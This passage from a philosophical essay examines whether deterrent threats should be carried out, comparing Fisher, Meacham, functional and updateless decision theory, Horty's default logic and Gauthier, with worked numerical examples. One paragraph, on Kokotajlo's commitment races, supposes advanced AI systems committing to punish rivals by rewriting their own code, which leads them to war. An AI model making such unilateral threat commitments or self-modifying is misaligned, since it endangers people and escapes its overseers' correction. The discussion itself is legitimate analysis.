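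Fisher's theory thus implies that retaliating is rational after an hour but irrational after a year, although the losses from retaliating are the same. Some delay between the two must be just long enough to make retaliation irrational. A supporter could answer that the attacker was responding to the defender's character at the time of the attack, and that a government with new officers and new orders no longer has quite that character. This answer is reasonable if the attacker did not foresee the change. But a transparent defender would be worse off for changing, because an attacker who expected a long pause would also expect no retaliation.

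Let *s* be the probability that an attack would lead to a pause long enough to move the critical point. A defender who follows Fisher's theory retaliates with probability 1 − *s*. If the chance of attack again falls linearly as the probability of retaliation rises, the defender's expected utility is 90 − 46*s* + 20*s*². This is 90 if there is no chance of such a pause, 79.75 if the chance is one in four, and 64, the same as for open restraint, if the pause is certain. The defender would therefore do well to buy weapons it can fire at once, or to forbid any review of its orders during a war.

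A pause before the attack causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the attacker studies the defender in January, gives an irrevocable order, and strikes in March. The critical point is February if the defender has a natural opportunity to change its dispositions then. The change would come too late to affect the attacker's decision, so the restraining disposition is already better, even though no attack has happened yet.

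Fisher requires the critical point in Newcomb's problem to come before the predictor fills the box. This is easy to accept if she fills it on the afternoon of the choice. If she filled it a year ago, the person choosing has probably had many natural opportunities to change their disposition since then. Fisher would then have to recommend taking both boxes, or explain why an earlier opportunity counts when the definition of the critical point picks out the latest one.

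### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arrives at an early standpoint by considering people who cannot bind themselves, meaning that they cannot irrevocably commit to a future course of action. In one of his cases, Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she gains by taking the one in front of her. The standard theory therefore leads her to take them all, leaving her with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden by stopping after a hundred pieces.

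Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, think it shows only that the ability to bind oneself is useful. If Eve could bind herself, the standard theory would let her commit to a finite number of pieces. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Showing that a theory would give good advice in one situation does not defend the bad advice it gives in another.

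He then constructs a rule that helps even people who cannot bind themselves, which he calls cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her beliefs, her utilities and her options at the time. We rate each strategy *S* by

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

where *ic*(*w* : *S*) is the probability the agent initially gave to the possible world *w*, supposing that she follows *S*, and *iu*(*w*) is the utility she initially gave to that world. She should perform whichever act the best strategy assigns to her present problem. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the start. Unlike resolute choice, this doesn't require her to have made a plan.

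An attack affects the defender's choice only by determining which part of the strategy applies. The defender now believes that an attack has happened, so it follows what the best strategy prescribes for that belief. But it still rates the strategies by its initial beliefs, which treat an attack as only a possibility. By those beliefs, "retaliate if attacked" is worth 90 and "hold back if attacked" is worth 64, so the defender retaliates.

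Meacham discusses a close parallel, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes once they can see what is inside. The predictor expects this, so they nearly always find the $1 million missing. A follower of the evidential version of cohesive decision theory takes only one box whatever she sees, so she nearly always finds the $1 million there. In the rare case that the predictor is wrong about her, she leaves with an empty box when she could have had $1,000.

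Meacham counts this among the theory's counterintuitive consequences. Another concerns an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but will probably drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. For the same reason, the theory could recommend that a defender rely on a threat the defender knows it will lose the nerve to carry out. Meacham argues only that the standard theory's failures make rules like his more attractive, and he allows that some form of the standard theory may still be the most plausible.

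### Functional and updateless decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) hold that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best results. If a predictor works out this function's output, a different output would have meant a different prediction. According to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critical essay, the agent chooses as if she were settling the output at the start of time.

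Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people who follow functional decision theory do better than causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem, better than evidential decision theorists in the smoking case, and better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. In the hitchhiker problem, a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. By then he is already safe, so paying no longer benefits him. A man who follows functional decision theory pays anyway, and the driver rescues him because she predicts this.

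After an attack, a defender who follows this theory considers what would have happened if its decision function had output "retaliate when attacked". An attacker who had worked out this output would have attacked with a probability of only 0.1, so the defender again compares 90 with 64 and retaliates. The defender knows that the peaceful outcome did not happen but still gives it weight. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent may have to imagine having observed something else, and may do badly given what she actually observed.

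This verdict depends on how the attacker made its prediction. MacAskill points out that someone can predict a choice without reproducing the reasoning behind it, for instance by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He thinks the most natural reading of functional decision theory treats this as a mere correlation, which the agent should ignore. On that reading, if the attacker judged the defender only by how similar countries had behaved, the defender should hold back. To be sure of the verdict, we would need a general way to work out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares leave this as the main open question for their theory.

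Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, is simpler to apply here. The agent chooses a policy that assigns an act to each state of information she might be in, and she evaluates whole policies using the probabilities she started with. If attacked, the defender carries out the part of its policy that covers an attack, as it does on Meacham's view. The defender therefore retaliates, provided its starting probabilities connect its policy with the attacker's behaviour.

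MacAskill objects that a person should not rely on her starting probabilities once she has learned more. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory in a comment on MacAskill's essay, agrees, but replies that the theory gives the same answer, because the best policy in advance was to taste both and choose whichever you liked more.

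The two approaches recommend different actions only when someone has responded to the policy itself. If the chance of attack were *p* whatever the defender's policy, a policy of retaliation would be worth 100 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of restraint would be worth 40*p* more, so even an updateless defender would hold back. In the running example, the updateless defender retaliates only because a policy of restraint would raise the chance of attack.

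An updateless defender can also use what it learns about the attacker. Suppose the 0.1 chance of attack comes entirely from fanatics who would attack anyone, and captured documents reliably identify them afterwards. The defender could adopt the policy of retaliating against everyone except fanatics. Calculating attackers would still stay away, and the defender would get 40 instead of 0 when a fanatic struck, so the policy is worth 94. Under the theory, the defender should therefore hold back after an attack by a fanatic. It could not treat the attack itself as evidence of fanaticism, because the exception would then cover every attacker.

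### Standpoints that come too late or too early

Gary Drescher, a writer on decision theory, raised a difficulty for Fisher about predictors who act before the agent exists. Suppose the predictor examined the state of the universe a billion years ago and used it to decide whether to fill the box. People living now could not shape their dispositions before the prediction, so their critical point comes after it. The disposition to take both boxes is then better by $1,000, and Fisher's theory recommends it, although people who take one box still nearly always end up richer.

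The causal and evidential versions of Meacham's theory recommend different choices in this case. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself at birth would bind herself to take both boxes, because it would already be too late to influence the prediction. An evidential decision theorist would bind herself to take one. Similarly, an attacker could decide whether to attack a country using a prediction of its behaviour made before it was founded.

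| Theory | After an attack by someone who read the defender's disposition | After an attack by someone who predicted its behaviour before it existed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Hold back | Hold back |
| Fisher | Retaliate, unless a long pause has moved the critical point | Hold back |
| Meacham, causal version | Retaliate | Hold back |
| Meacham, evidential version | Retaliate | Retaliate |
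| Functional decision theory | Retaliate, if the attacker worked out the output of its decision function | Retaliate, on the same condition |
| Updateless decision theory | Retaliate | Retaliate, if its starting probabilities connect its policy with the prediction |

A supporter of Fisher could move the critical point back before the agent's birth, by treating whatever eventually produced the agent as already having dispositions. But it is hard to see how that point could be a natural opportunity to shape the agent's character. An earlier standpoint also creates problems, as Schwarz shows with a case he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably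 than not at all. According to the theory, he should therefore have children.

On Fisher's original theory, the man's existence is already settled at the critical point, so he can remain childless and happy. If we move the critical point back far enough to deal with Drescher's predictor, we risk giving him the same bad advice as functional decision theory.

The choice of standpoint may also be arbitrary. Meacham admits that there seems to be no special reason to use the beliefs an agent happened to have first, and prefers the beliefs she ought to have had with no evidence. Critics have asked him why she should do what seems reasonable by any earlier beliefs rather than by her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current beliefs, his critics are assuming that the standard theory is correct. In his view, we should accept the rule to the extent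 that its verdicts are intuitively right. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory depend on cases like the observed attack, where intuitions conflict.

### Acts that the agent knows will be disastrous

In Schwarz's example, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, though not infallible, and you will never be in a similar situation again. According to functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers seldom approach people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer prevent that. But he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

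In MacAskill's bomb case, acting on the disposition you would have chosen beforehand kills you. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and you learn from a note that she did. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to your choice. MacAskill argues that a follower of functional decision theory would have to take the left box.

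Someone who always takes the left box pays nothing and has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while someone who always takes the right box almost certainly pays $100. If utility were proportional to money, always taking the left box would be the better policy in advance unless death were worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. In deterrence, the retaliatory defender likewise accepts a small chance of a loss for a much more likely benefit.

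MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. Taking the left box violates this principle, as does retaliating after an attack in the running example.

Demski replies that we should not judge the bomb case only from the moment when you see the bomb, because the description includes the predictor's error rate and so implies that things could have gone differently. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does over all the outcomes that account allows. MacAskill can accept this as an explanation of why the policy is good in advance, but he denies that it justifies taking the left box when you can see the bomb, much as Parfit denies that the benefits of a disposition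 justify acting on it.

Another reply under MacAskill's essay points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, the bomb in front of you shows that the predictor has made a rare mistake. An updateless agent could then take the left box when it looks empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. If the simulated person also saw a bomb, this solution is not available, and the reply's author concedes that the objection works against applying the theory to human beings. Deterrence resembles this harder version, because the attacker has to predict what the defender would do after an attack.

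Supporters of functional decision theory also argue that its followers get more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on what we measure. Among people already facing blackmail, those who follow causal decision theory do better, but followers of functional decision theory face blackmail less often. Even an engineer who wanted to build the agent with the best lifetime prospects would not always choose functional decision theory, since someone might punish its followers. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses the distinction between desirable dispositions and rational choices to argue against Yudkowsky's proposal that we decide what is reasonable by finding out which agents end up rich.

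*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a post that discusses a variant of the bomb case, offers a more conciliatory response. It keeps the practical recommendations of theories like Yudkowsky's but presents them as something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. On this view, a defender that retaliates is doing its part in an arrangement that benefited its earlier self. This makes retaliation easier to understand, but a defender that cares only about the outcomes it can still affect has no evident reason to cooperate.

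### Rivals who commit first

So far only the defender has chosen its policy before the case begins, but an attacker can do the same. Suppose the attacker could commit to striking regardless of the defender's disposition. If the defender learned of this commitment before settling its own policy, it would do best to hold back, and it would get 40. If the defender committed to retaliation first and the attacker then adapted, the defender could expect 90. If each committed without knowing about the other's commitment, the attacker would strike, the defender would retaliate, and the defender would get 0.

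In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that such situations encourage people to commit as early as possible. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

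Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other's commitment, not simply on when each commits. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it. Kokotajlo says becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An updateless defender might refuse to adapt even after learning that the attacker is committed, because a policy of adapting would have encouraged the attacker to commit. But an updateless attacker could reason the same way, and then neither would give in.

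Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because doing so takes time that a rival may use to commit first. He imagines two advanced AI systems that each decide, after only a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas about which demands are fair differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

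He also considers the objection that people today fairly rarely make threats that are harmful to carry out. He answers that AI systems might commit themselves much more easily, by changing their own code, and might care less about their reputations. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

The earlier policy of sparing fanatics shows how hard it is to design a commitment that avoids the race. If the defender spares everyone it cannot deter, a calculating attacker has a reason to make itself impossible to deter. The defender could instead spare only those who would have attacked anyway, and retaliate against those who bound themselves to exploit the policy. It would then need to know both what the attacker had committed to and why.

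If two sides would otherwise commit themselves without knowing about each other's commitments, a waiting period might give them a chance to avoid the worst outcome. Each side would announce a provisional commitment and could withdraw it after seeing the other's. But each would also gain by convincing the other, before the period ended, that it would never withdraw.

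## Ranking dispositions by content

The policy of sparing fanatics was worth 94 points to the defender, against 90 for retaliating after every attack. Both figures come from the same point before the attack, so the policy did better only because of what it covered. We might therefore settle a conflict between dispositions by looking at what each one leads its holder to do. A sensible disposition might have exceptions or give way to a more specific one. Gauthier came to think that it also matters whether someone is keeping an assurance or carrying out a threat. Darwall restricts the Inheritance Principle to dispositions to follow a principle, which is another requirement about content, but the retaliatory disposition meets it.

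### Exceptions that attackers can exploit

A defender would most like to adopt the exception "retaliate, unless retaliation would be disastrous". As with the islander's bomber, attackers who know about the exception will choose attacks that qualify for it. Suppose an attacker can strike lightly, so that retaliating would do the defender little harm, or so heavily that retaliating would be a disaster. The attacker can then avoid retaliation by striking heavily, so the chance of attack rises to 0.6, as it would under open restraint. The defender may end up worse off than under open restraint. If a heavy attack leaves it with 20 instead of 40, its expected utility is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, compared with 64 under open restraint, which gives attackers no reason to prefer the heavy attack.

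An exception for accidents works better. Suppose that a retaliatory defender now faces only accidental attacks, such as a missile launched by a faulty computer, and that the probability of one is 0.1. If the defender can recognise accidents and holds back after them, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, compared with 90 if it retaliates. The exception does not encourage more attacks, because accidents are unintended and deliberate attackers still expect retaliation.

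But they may try to make a deliberate attack look like an accident. Let *p* be the probability of any attack, including real accidents, once the defender has adopted the exception. If the defender holds back after every attack, its expected utility is 100 × (1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 100 − 60*p*. This is more than 90 only if *p* is below one sixth. Real accidents account for 0.1, so the exception is worth adopting only if feigned accidents add less than about 0.067.

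The defender could protect itself by demanding better evidence. Suppose it recognises a proportion *h* of real accidents and retaliates after the rest. The threat of retaliation currently removes a further 0.5 chance of deliberate attack, and we can suppose that a proportion *f* of this chance returns because some attackers know they could pass the defender's test. The expected utility is then

100 × (0.9 − 0.5*f*) + 40 × (0.1*h* + 0.5*f*) = 90 + 4*h* − 30*f*

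A lenient test that recognises every accident but lets through one deceiver in ten is worth 91, while a strict test that recognises only half of all accidents but lets through one in fifty is worth 91.4. The defender should therefore worry much more about excusing an attacker than about punishing an accident, although the strict test would harm innocent people on the other side. If their deaths count among the defender's losses, the value of 0 assigned to the outcome after retaliation has to include them.

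Exceptions of this kind make the two dispositions conflict less often, but they do not help after an attack that the defender recognises as deliberate.

### When the more specific rule prevails

Logicians have a general method for deciding which of two conflicting rules is the exception. They call a rule a default, or defeasible, if it holds only when nothing special interferes. *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (2025) states the usual principle that a conclusion from a more specific condition overrides one from a less specific condition. For example, birds typically fly, but penguins don't. If we learn that Tweety the bird is a penguin, we conclude that Tweety cannot fly.

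The principle applies to obligations too. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), one ought not to kill a dog, but one ought to kill a dog that is gravely attacking a child. The logic compares the two obligations and adds the condition of the specific one to the general one as a constraint, so the prohibition no longer covers a dog gravely attacking a child. Specificity thus produces exceptions without requiring a full list of them in advance.

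One rule is more specific than another if every case that meets its condition also meets the other rule's condition, but not the other way round. A rule about penguins, for example, is more specific than a rule about birds. The defender's dispositions are not related in this way. The retaliatory disposition applies when someone has attacked, and the restraining disposition applies when hitting back would only add to one's losses. The second condition can be met without an attack, as when a lender considers suing a borrower who has nothing left. The first can be met without the second, as when a country that has been attacked could recover its territory by fighting back. Both conditions are met when retaliating against an attack would be pointless, but neither disposition is more specific than the other, so the specificity principle does not rank them.

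Rewording the restraining disposition as "hold back after an attack if retaliation would only add to my losses" makes it more specific than "retaliate after any attack", so it would prevail. But we can also reword the retaliatory disposition, as "retaliate after an attack even if retaliation would only add to my losses". The conditions are then identical, and the principle again does not rank the two dispositions. The second rewording is also closer to what a deterrent threat has to mean, since the attacker in the example would have nothing to fear from a defender that retaliated only when it was useful.

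We trust the specific rule that penguins don't fly over the general rule that birds fly because it gives a better answer about penguins. Whoever states the specific rule already knows that penguins are birds and has taken this into account. A supporter of retaliation could draw a parallel, since a defender that adopts the retaliatory disposition already knows that retaliation would be useless after an attack. But the defender accepted a useless act in order to influence the attacker, which gives us no evidence that retaliating will turn out better than holding back.

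Specificity is most persuasive when following the exception involves no loss. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) analyses a standard example in which one should not eat with one's fingers, but should if the food is asparagus. On its account, eating asparagus with one's fingers is just as good as eating something else with a fork, other things being equal. But for the defender, an attack followed by retaliation is worth 0, while peace is worth 100. Even after the attack, the defender could still have had 40 by holding back.

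### Horty on priorities among reasons

If specificity does not rank the two dispositions, something else might. The philosopher John Horty bases his theory of conflicting reasons on default logic, a formal system Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. As *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) explains, a default rule in Reiter's system has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. We may accept the consequent if the prerequisite is true and each justification is consistent with what we already accept. We apply the rules until none adds anything new, and call the resulting set of conclusions an extension.

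After an attack, the defender has one rule that leads from "I have been attacked" to "I should retaliate", and another that leads from "retaliation would only add to my losses" to "I should hold back". Whichever rule it applies first blocks the other, because the second conclusion would be inconsistent with what it has already accepted. The defender therefore has two extensions, one for each act. Delgrande and Schaub point out that default logic does not enforce specificity by itself and describe a method for adding it. Their method identifies sets of rules with specificity conflicts, so it would not help here.

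In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), Horty treats the premises of default rules as reasons and ranks the rules by priority. Priority may come from sources such as a rule's specificity, the authority of whoever issued it, or the reliability of a witness. If the retaliatory rule has priority, the defender's only extension supports retaliating, and if the restraining rule has priority, the only extension supports holding back.

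Horty also lets us derive the priorities by default reasoning, so the defender could try to work out which rule deserves priority. A maximizer would naturally prefer the disposition with more expected utility. But the comparisons made before and after the attack favour different dispositions, so the defender would have two conflicting rules for assigning priorities and would need a further priority to choose between them.

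We often think of priority as weight. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give the example of someone who has promised to meet Emma for lunch and on the way sees a friend, Max, drowning in a canal. The reason to save Max is weightier, so it wins. They stress that a reason can also lose without being outweighed. If Eric tells you that an animal is a bird, and Rachael then tells you that Eric cannot recognise birds, she removes your reason for thinking it is a bird without giving you any evidence that it isn't. Philosophers call this undercutting, and they call defeat by a weightier opposing reason rebutting.

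Both sides of the dispute about retaliation can use this distinction. For Parfit, the failure of deterrence removes the reason for retaliating, so nothing is left to weigh against the loss of 40 points. For someone who thinks commitments exclude certain considerations, adopting a policy of retaliation removes that loss from the defender's deliberation, much as a promise can exclude the inconvenience of keeping it. Horty's 2007 paper covers both undercutting and exclusionary reasons, so its logic can represent either view and show precisely where they differ. Choosing between them requires an argument about commitments.

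### What follows if the conflict remains

Someone might stop looking for a priority and accept that the defender ought to retaliate and also ought not to. Nair and Horty show that this has strange consequences if we also accept two plausible principles. The first is that if we ought to do something, we ought to do whatever it entails. The second is that if we ought to do each of two things, and they are consistent, we ought to do both. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. Since meeting Sam entails meeting Sam or throwing Sam into a canal, you ought to do one or the other. This is consistent with not meeting Sam, so you ought to satisfy both requirements, and the only way to do that is to throw Sam into the canal. If the defender ought to retaliate and also ought not to, the same reasoning implies that it ought to burn down its own capital.

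We could avoid this by rejecting one of the principles, but the defender would still have to act. Thomason (2012), in a review of Horty's later book, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, describes two ways of drawing conclusions from several extensions. A credulous reasoner accepts a conclusion if some extension supports it, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what all the extensions have in common. Thomason thinks Horty has shown that both can be reasonable ways to decide what we ought to do, but that neither is suitable for choosing between plans. Some plans are better than others, so we should not simply pick one, and what several plans have in common may not be a coherent plan. If both of the defender's plans begin by evacuating the border, for example, the sceptic can recommend the evacuation but cannot say whether to retaliate afterwards.

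Courts face a related difficulty when earlier decisions conflict. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops Horty's suggestion that a court should then avoid introducing any new inconsistency. On this approach, a decision ranks the reason the court relied on above all the opposing reasons present in the case.

We can apply this to a defender that has already responded to two deliberate attacks. It had publicly threatened to punish the first, and it retaliated despite the losses, giving only the deliberateness of the attack as its reason. The second did slight damage, and the defender held back, giving only the losses that retaliation would bring as its reason. These two decisions rank deliberateness and losses in opposite ways. The defender now faces a third deliberate attack, which it had publicly threatened to punish, which did slight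 damage, and which it could punish only at a loss. It is not allowed to hold back because of the losses alone, since its first decision implies that deliberateness and a public threat together outrank them. But it is allowed to hold back because of both the losses and the slight damage, or to retaliate because of both the deliberateness and the threat.

Canavotto proves that a court following this rule always has some permitted decision and never has contradictory duties. This avoids the absurdity about the canal. But the rule can permit both outcomes, as it does here. A defender whose record permits either response gives the attacker only a weak reason to stay away, and a defender facing its first attack would have no record.

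### Gauthier's harvest case

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier instead asks whether a person who carries out a commitment is better off than if she had never made it. This test separates assurances from most threats.

His main example, adapted from Hume, concerns two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's in a fortnight. Suppose harvesting alone is worth 50 to each and helping each other is worth 70. If the neighbour helps first and the farmer does not return the help, the farmer gets 85. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so her reputation does not matter to her, and she is indifferent to the neighbour's welfare. Once she has had the help, she would lose 15 by returning it. The neighbour can see this and refuses to help, so each gets 50.

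The farmer would do better if she could sincerely assure the neighbour that she will return the help. She is a poor deceiver, and she cannot choose both to give a sincere assurance and to break it. Her best course of action as a whole is therefore to give the assurance and honour it, which earns her 70 points. Gauthier concludes that this gives her a reason to help when the time comes.

Gauthier considers an objector who accepts that this is a reason to honour the assurance but thinks the 15 points are a stronger reason to break it. He answers that the farmer would know this in advance, so she could not sincerely give the assurance and would get only 50 points. The objector then suggests that the strength of her reasons might change, so that the best course of action matters most when she gives the assurance and the 15 points when she has to honour it. But if she can foresee the change, she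 will again expect to break her word. She can sincerely give the assurance only if she thinks she will still have sufficient reason to honour it later.

The objector's last suggestion is that she should make herself believe, falsely, that returning the help is rational. This is close to Parfit's view, though Gauthier does not claim an exact match. Gauthier thinks the suggestion wrongly treats acts like beliefs. Truth is a standard for beliefs that does not depend on how we reason, so it can be useful to hold a belief that good reasoning would not support. The objector assumes that acts have a similar standard, which is whether they make the agent's life go best from then on, but Gauthier denies this. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it does most to make our lives go well, including through the benefits of acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.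 An act is rational if this way of deliberating supports it.

Parfit would not accept the last step. A farmer whose aim is that her life go well does seem to have a standard for each act, which is how well her life would go if she performed it. Gauthier admits that the objector's view is consistent, but he argues that we should not accept a theory on which rational deliberation defeats its own aim if another theory avoids this.

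### Which commitments a rational person honours

Gauthier still has to explain which commitments should limit a person's later choices. He starts with the idea that an act is "intentionally compatible" with her earlier actions if she could have taken them while intending that act. Someone who buys a plane ticket to Boston may rationally not use it, because she could have bought it without intending to fly. But she could not have given a sincere assurance while intending to break it.

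A rule that allowed only compatible acts would be too strict. Suppose someone promises to meet you tomorrow whatever happens, having forgotten that she needs the time to prepare for a very important interview. Breaking the promise would only slightly inconvenience you, and Gauthier thinks it would clearly be rational. But a rule that she has to honour only those commitments that it was rational to make would be too lenient. Suppose she offers $100 for something that you would have sold for $50, as she should have known. Since she could have offered less, this rule would let her refuse to pay once she had the object. If you knew she reasoned like this, you would not sell her anything.

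His solution is to compare honouring the commitment with never having made one. If she expects to do at least as well by honouring it, she should choose the best act compatible with it. If she expects to do worse, the commitment was foolish, and she should choose the best of all the acts open to her. By this test, the promise to meet you was foolish, but the offer of $100 was not if the object is worth $100 to her. The farmer should return her neighbour's help, because she gets 70 by doing so and would have got 50 without the assurance.

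The same reasoning leads Gauthier to disagree with Kavka about the toxin puzzle. He thinks someone who has formed the intention to drink should do so, because she is better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than if she had never formed it. To those who find this mad, he replies that it would be rational for her to spend a night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that would release the toxin in the morning, if this were the only way to convince the donor. Making up her mind to drink is a better way to get the money, he argues, yet Kavka would still deny that she should drink. Gauthier takes this to show what is wrong with Kavka's theory, since a rational person would have to find a way around her own rationality to win the million dollars.

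### Why most threats fail the test

Threats have a different structure. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. One plans to stop contributing because he knows the other needs the lane and would maintain it alone. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If he ignores her and she carries out the threat, she has no usable lane. If she had never made the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers to having no usable lane.

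This is true in general of threats in Gauthier's sense, where the threatened act would harm the person making the threat. Telling a neighbour that you will not help him unless he helps you is not a threat in this sense. A person who makes a real threat would rather give in than carry it out, so unless she has misjudged the harm to herself, carrying it out will leave her worse off than if she had never made it. For the same reason, rule (B) did not support retaliation after a single attack.

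The difference comes from what happens when each commitment succeeds. A successful assurance gets the neighbour to help, after which the farmer has to do her part, whereas a successful threat never has to be carried out. So when the time comes to carry out a commitment, the farmer has evidence that her plan worked, while the defender has evidence that its plan failed. Gauthier recognises that this undermines his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence, and says he would not be altogether unhappy about that.

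When a defender's dispositions conflict, the test favours restraint after an attack, though it would favour keeping an agreement with a neighbour. But the attacker can apply the test too. A transparent defender that made a single threat could not sincerely intend to carry it out, and its expected utility would be 64.

### Risky assurances and larger policies

The test also excludes some valuable assurances. Gauthier describes a version of the harvest case in which the farmer's gain depends partly on chance. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to her. Mutual help is worth 8 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 with a probability of 0.2, so its expected value is 6.4. It seems rational for her to promise her help. But if she is unlucky, honouring the promise will leave her with 0, when she would have had 5 without making it. Under the test, she should then break the promise.

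She could offer to help only if she is lucky, but her neighbour would refuse. He gets 9 by harvesting alone, 10 if they help each other, and 0 if he helps and gets nothing back. The conditional offer would give him only 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which is less than he gets alone. So they harvest alone, although an unconditional promise would have improved both their prospects.

Someone might reply that a chance of gaining is itself a gain, so even an unlucky farmer was better off for having made the promise. This would justify keeping risky assurances, but the same reasoning would apply to threats. The retaliatory disposition gave the defender a better chance of peace, and if that chance still counts as a gain after the attack, the defender should retaliate.

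Gauthier instead compares whole policies. Someone with a policy of making and carrying out certain commitments should ask whether she is better off than if she had never had the policy. Suppose the farmer expects to make the same risky agreement with five different neighbours and is unlucky the first time. If she honours it, she gets 0 now and can expect 4 × 6.4 = 25.6 from the others, slightly more than the 25 she would get by always harvesting alone. With only four agreements, she could expect 19.2, less than the 20 from harvesting alone, so she should not honour the first.

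Policies can also make it rational to carry out non-apocalyptic threats, as with the firm that retaliates against price cuts and the defender that deterred one attack before a second came. Gauthier adds that threat policies may be rational only when some other people are irrational. A rational person might respond to someone who makes threats by adopting a policy of resisting them, and then threatening her would bring no benefit.

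Gauthier acknowledges that the theory no longer draws a sharp line between assurances and threats. It also becomes unclear which commitments we should count together. Suppose someone has gained 20 points from each of three harvest agreements, then makes a threat that fails, and carrying it out would lose her 40 points. If she has one policy for assurances and another for threats, she should not carry it out. If her policy is to carry out all her commitments, she should, because she would still be 20 points better off than with no policy. Under the test, it does not matter whether a narrower policy would have been better, just as it did not matter whether she could have offered $50 instead of $100. Gauthier gives no rule for deciding how broad a policy is.

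### Whether the baseline is justified

Even for a single commitment, the baseline could be wrong. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, discusses the related question of when complying with an agreement is irrational because it leaves us worse off. Gauthier answered that we should compare our situation with what it would have been if we had never met the other party. Viminitz thinks we should compare it with what it would have been if we had met but failed to agree.

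These baselines differ when the other party has created the problem that the agreement solves. Suppose a neighbour dams a farmer's stream, reducing the value of her harvest from 50 to 20. He then opens the dam in return for her sincere assurance that she will pay him 10 later. If she pays, she ends up with 40. This is more than the 20 she would have had without the assurance, so by the test in *Assure and Threaten* she should pay. But it is less than the 50 she would have had if he had never interacted with her, so a farmer who used that comparison would refuse. If the neighbour could foresee this, he might not open the dam, but he also might not have built it.

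Gauthier's own standard for judging ways of deliberating makes the baseline look even less secure. He says that we should judge them by the effects of using them, including the acts they make possible. We can compare three ways of deliberating by what a transparent person could expect from each at the start, if she makes one commitment at a time:

| Way of deliberating | Harvest | Risky harvest | Deterrence |
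|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the best act from now on | 50 | 5 | 64 |
| Honour a commitment only if this leaves you at least as well off as never making it | 70 | 5 | 64 |
| Honour any commitment that it was rational to make | 70 | 6.4 | 90 |

The third way does at least as well as the others in every column. Gauthier defended roughly this view in the 1980s, but gave it up because it requires a person to continue with a plan after she learns that the plan has made her life worse. This is a serious objection, but it relies on judging her acts by what she knows when she acts. If we judge the farmer's act in the same way, she should keep the 15 points. She cannot now choose the 50 points she would have had without the assurance, just as she could not choose the 85 points before her neighbour helped.

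Gauthier can answer that the two cases differ, because the farmer has not learned that her plan was a mistake. It gave her the most she could have got from any course open to her. This explains why someone might feel bound by a plan that has worked and free to abandon one that has failed. But, as Parfit argued about the islander whose disposition had once saved his life, it doesn't show that a past success gives someone a reason to accept a further loss. MacIntosh, who also rejects the 1994 theory, would rather have a rational person change her preferences.

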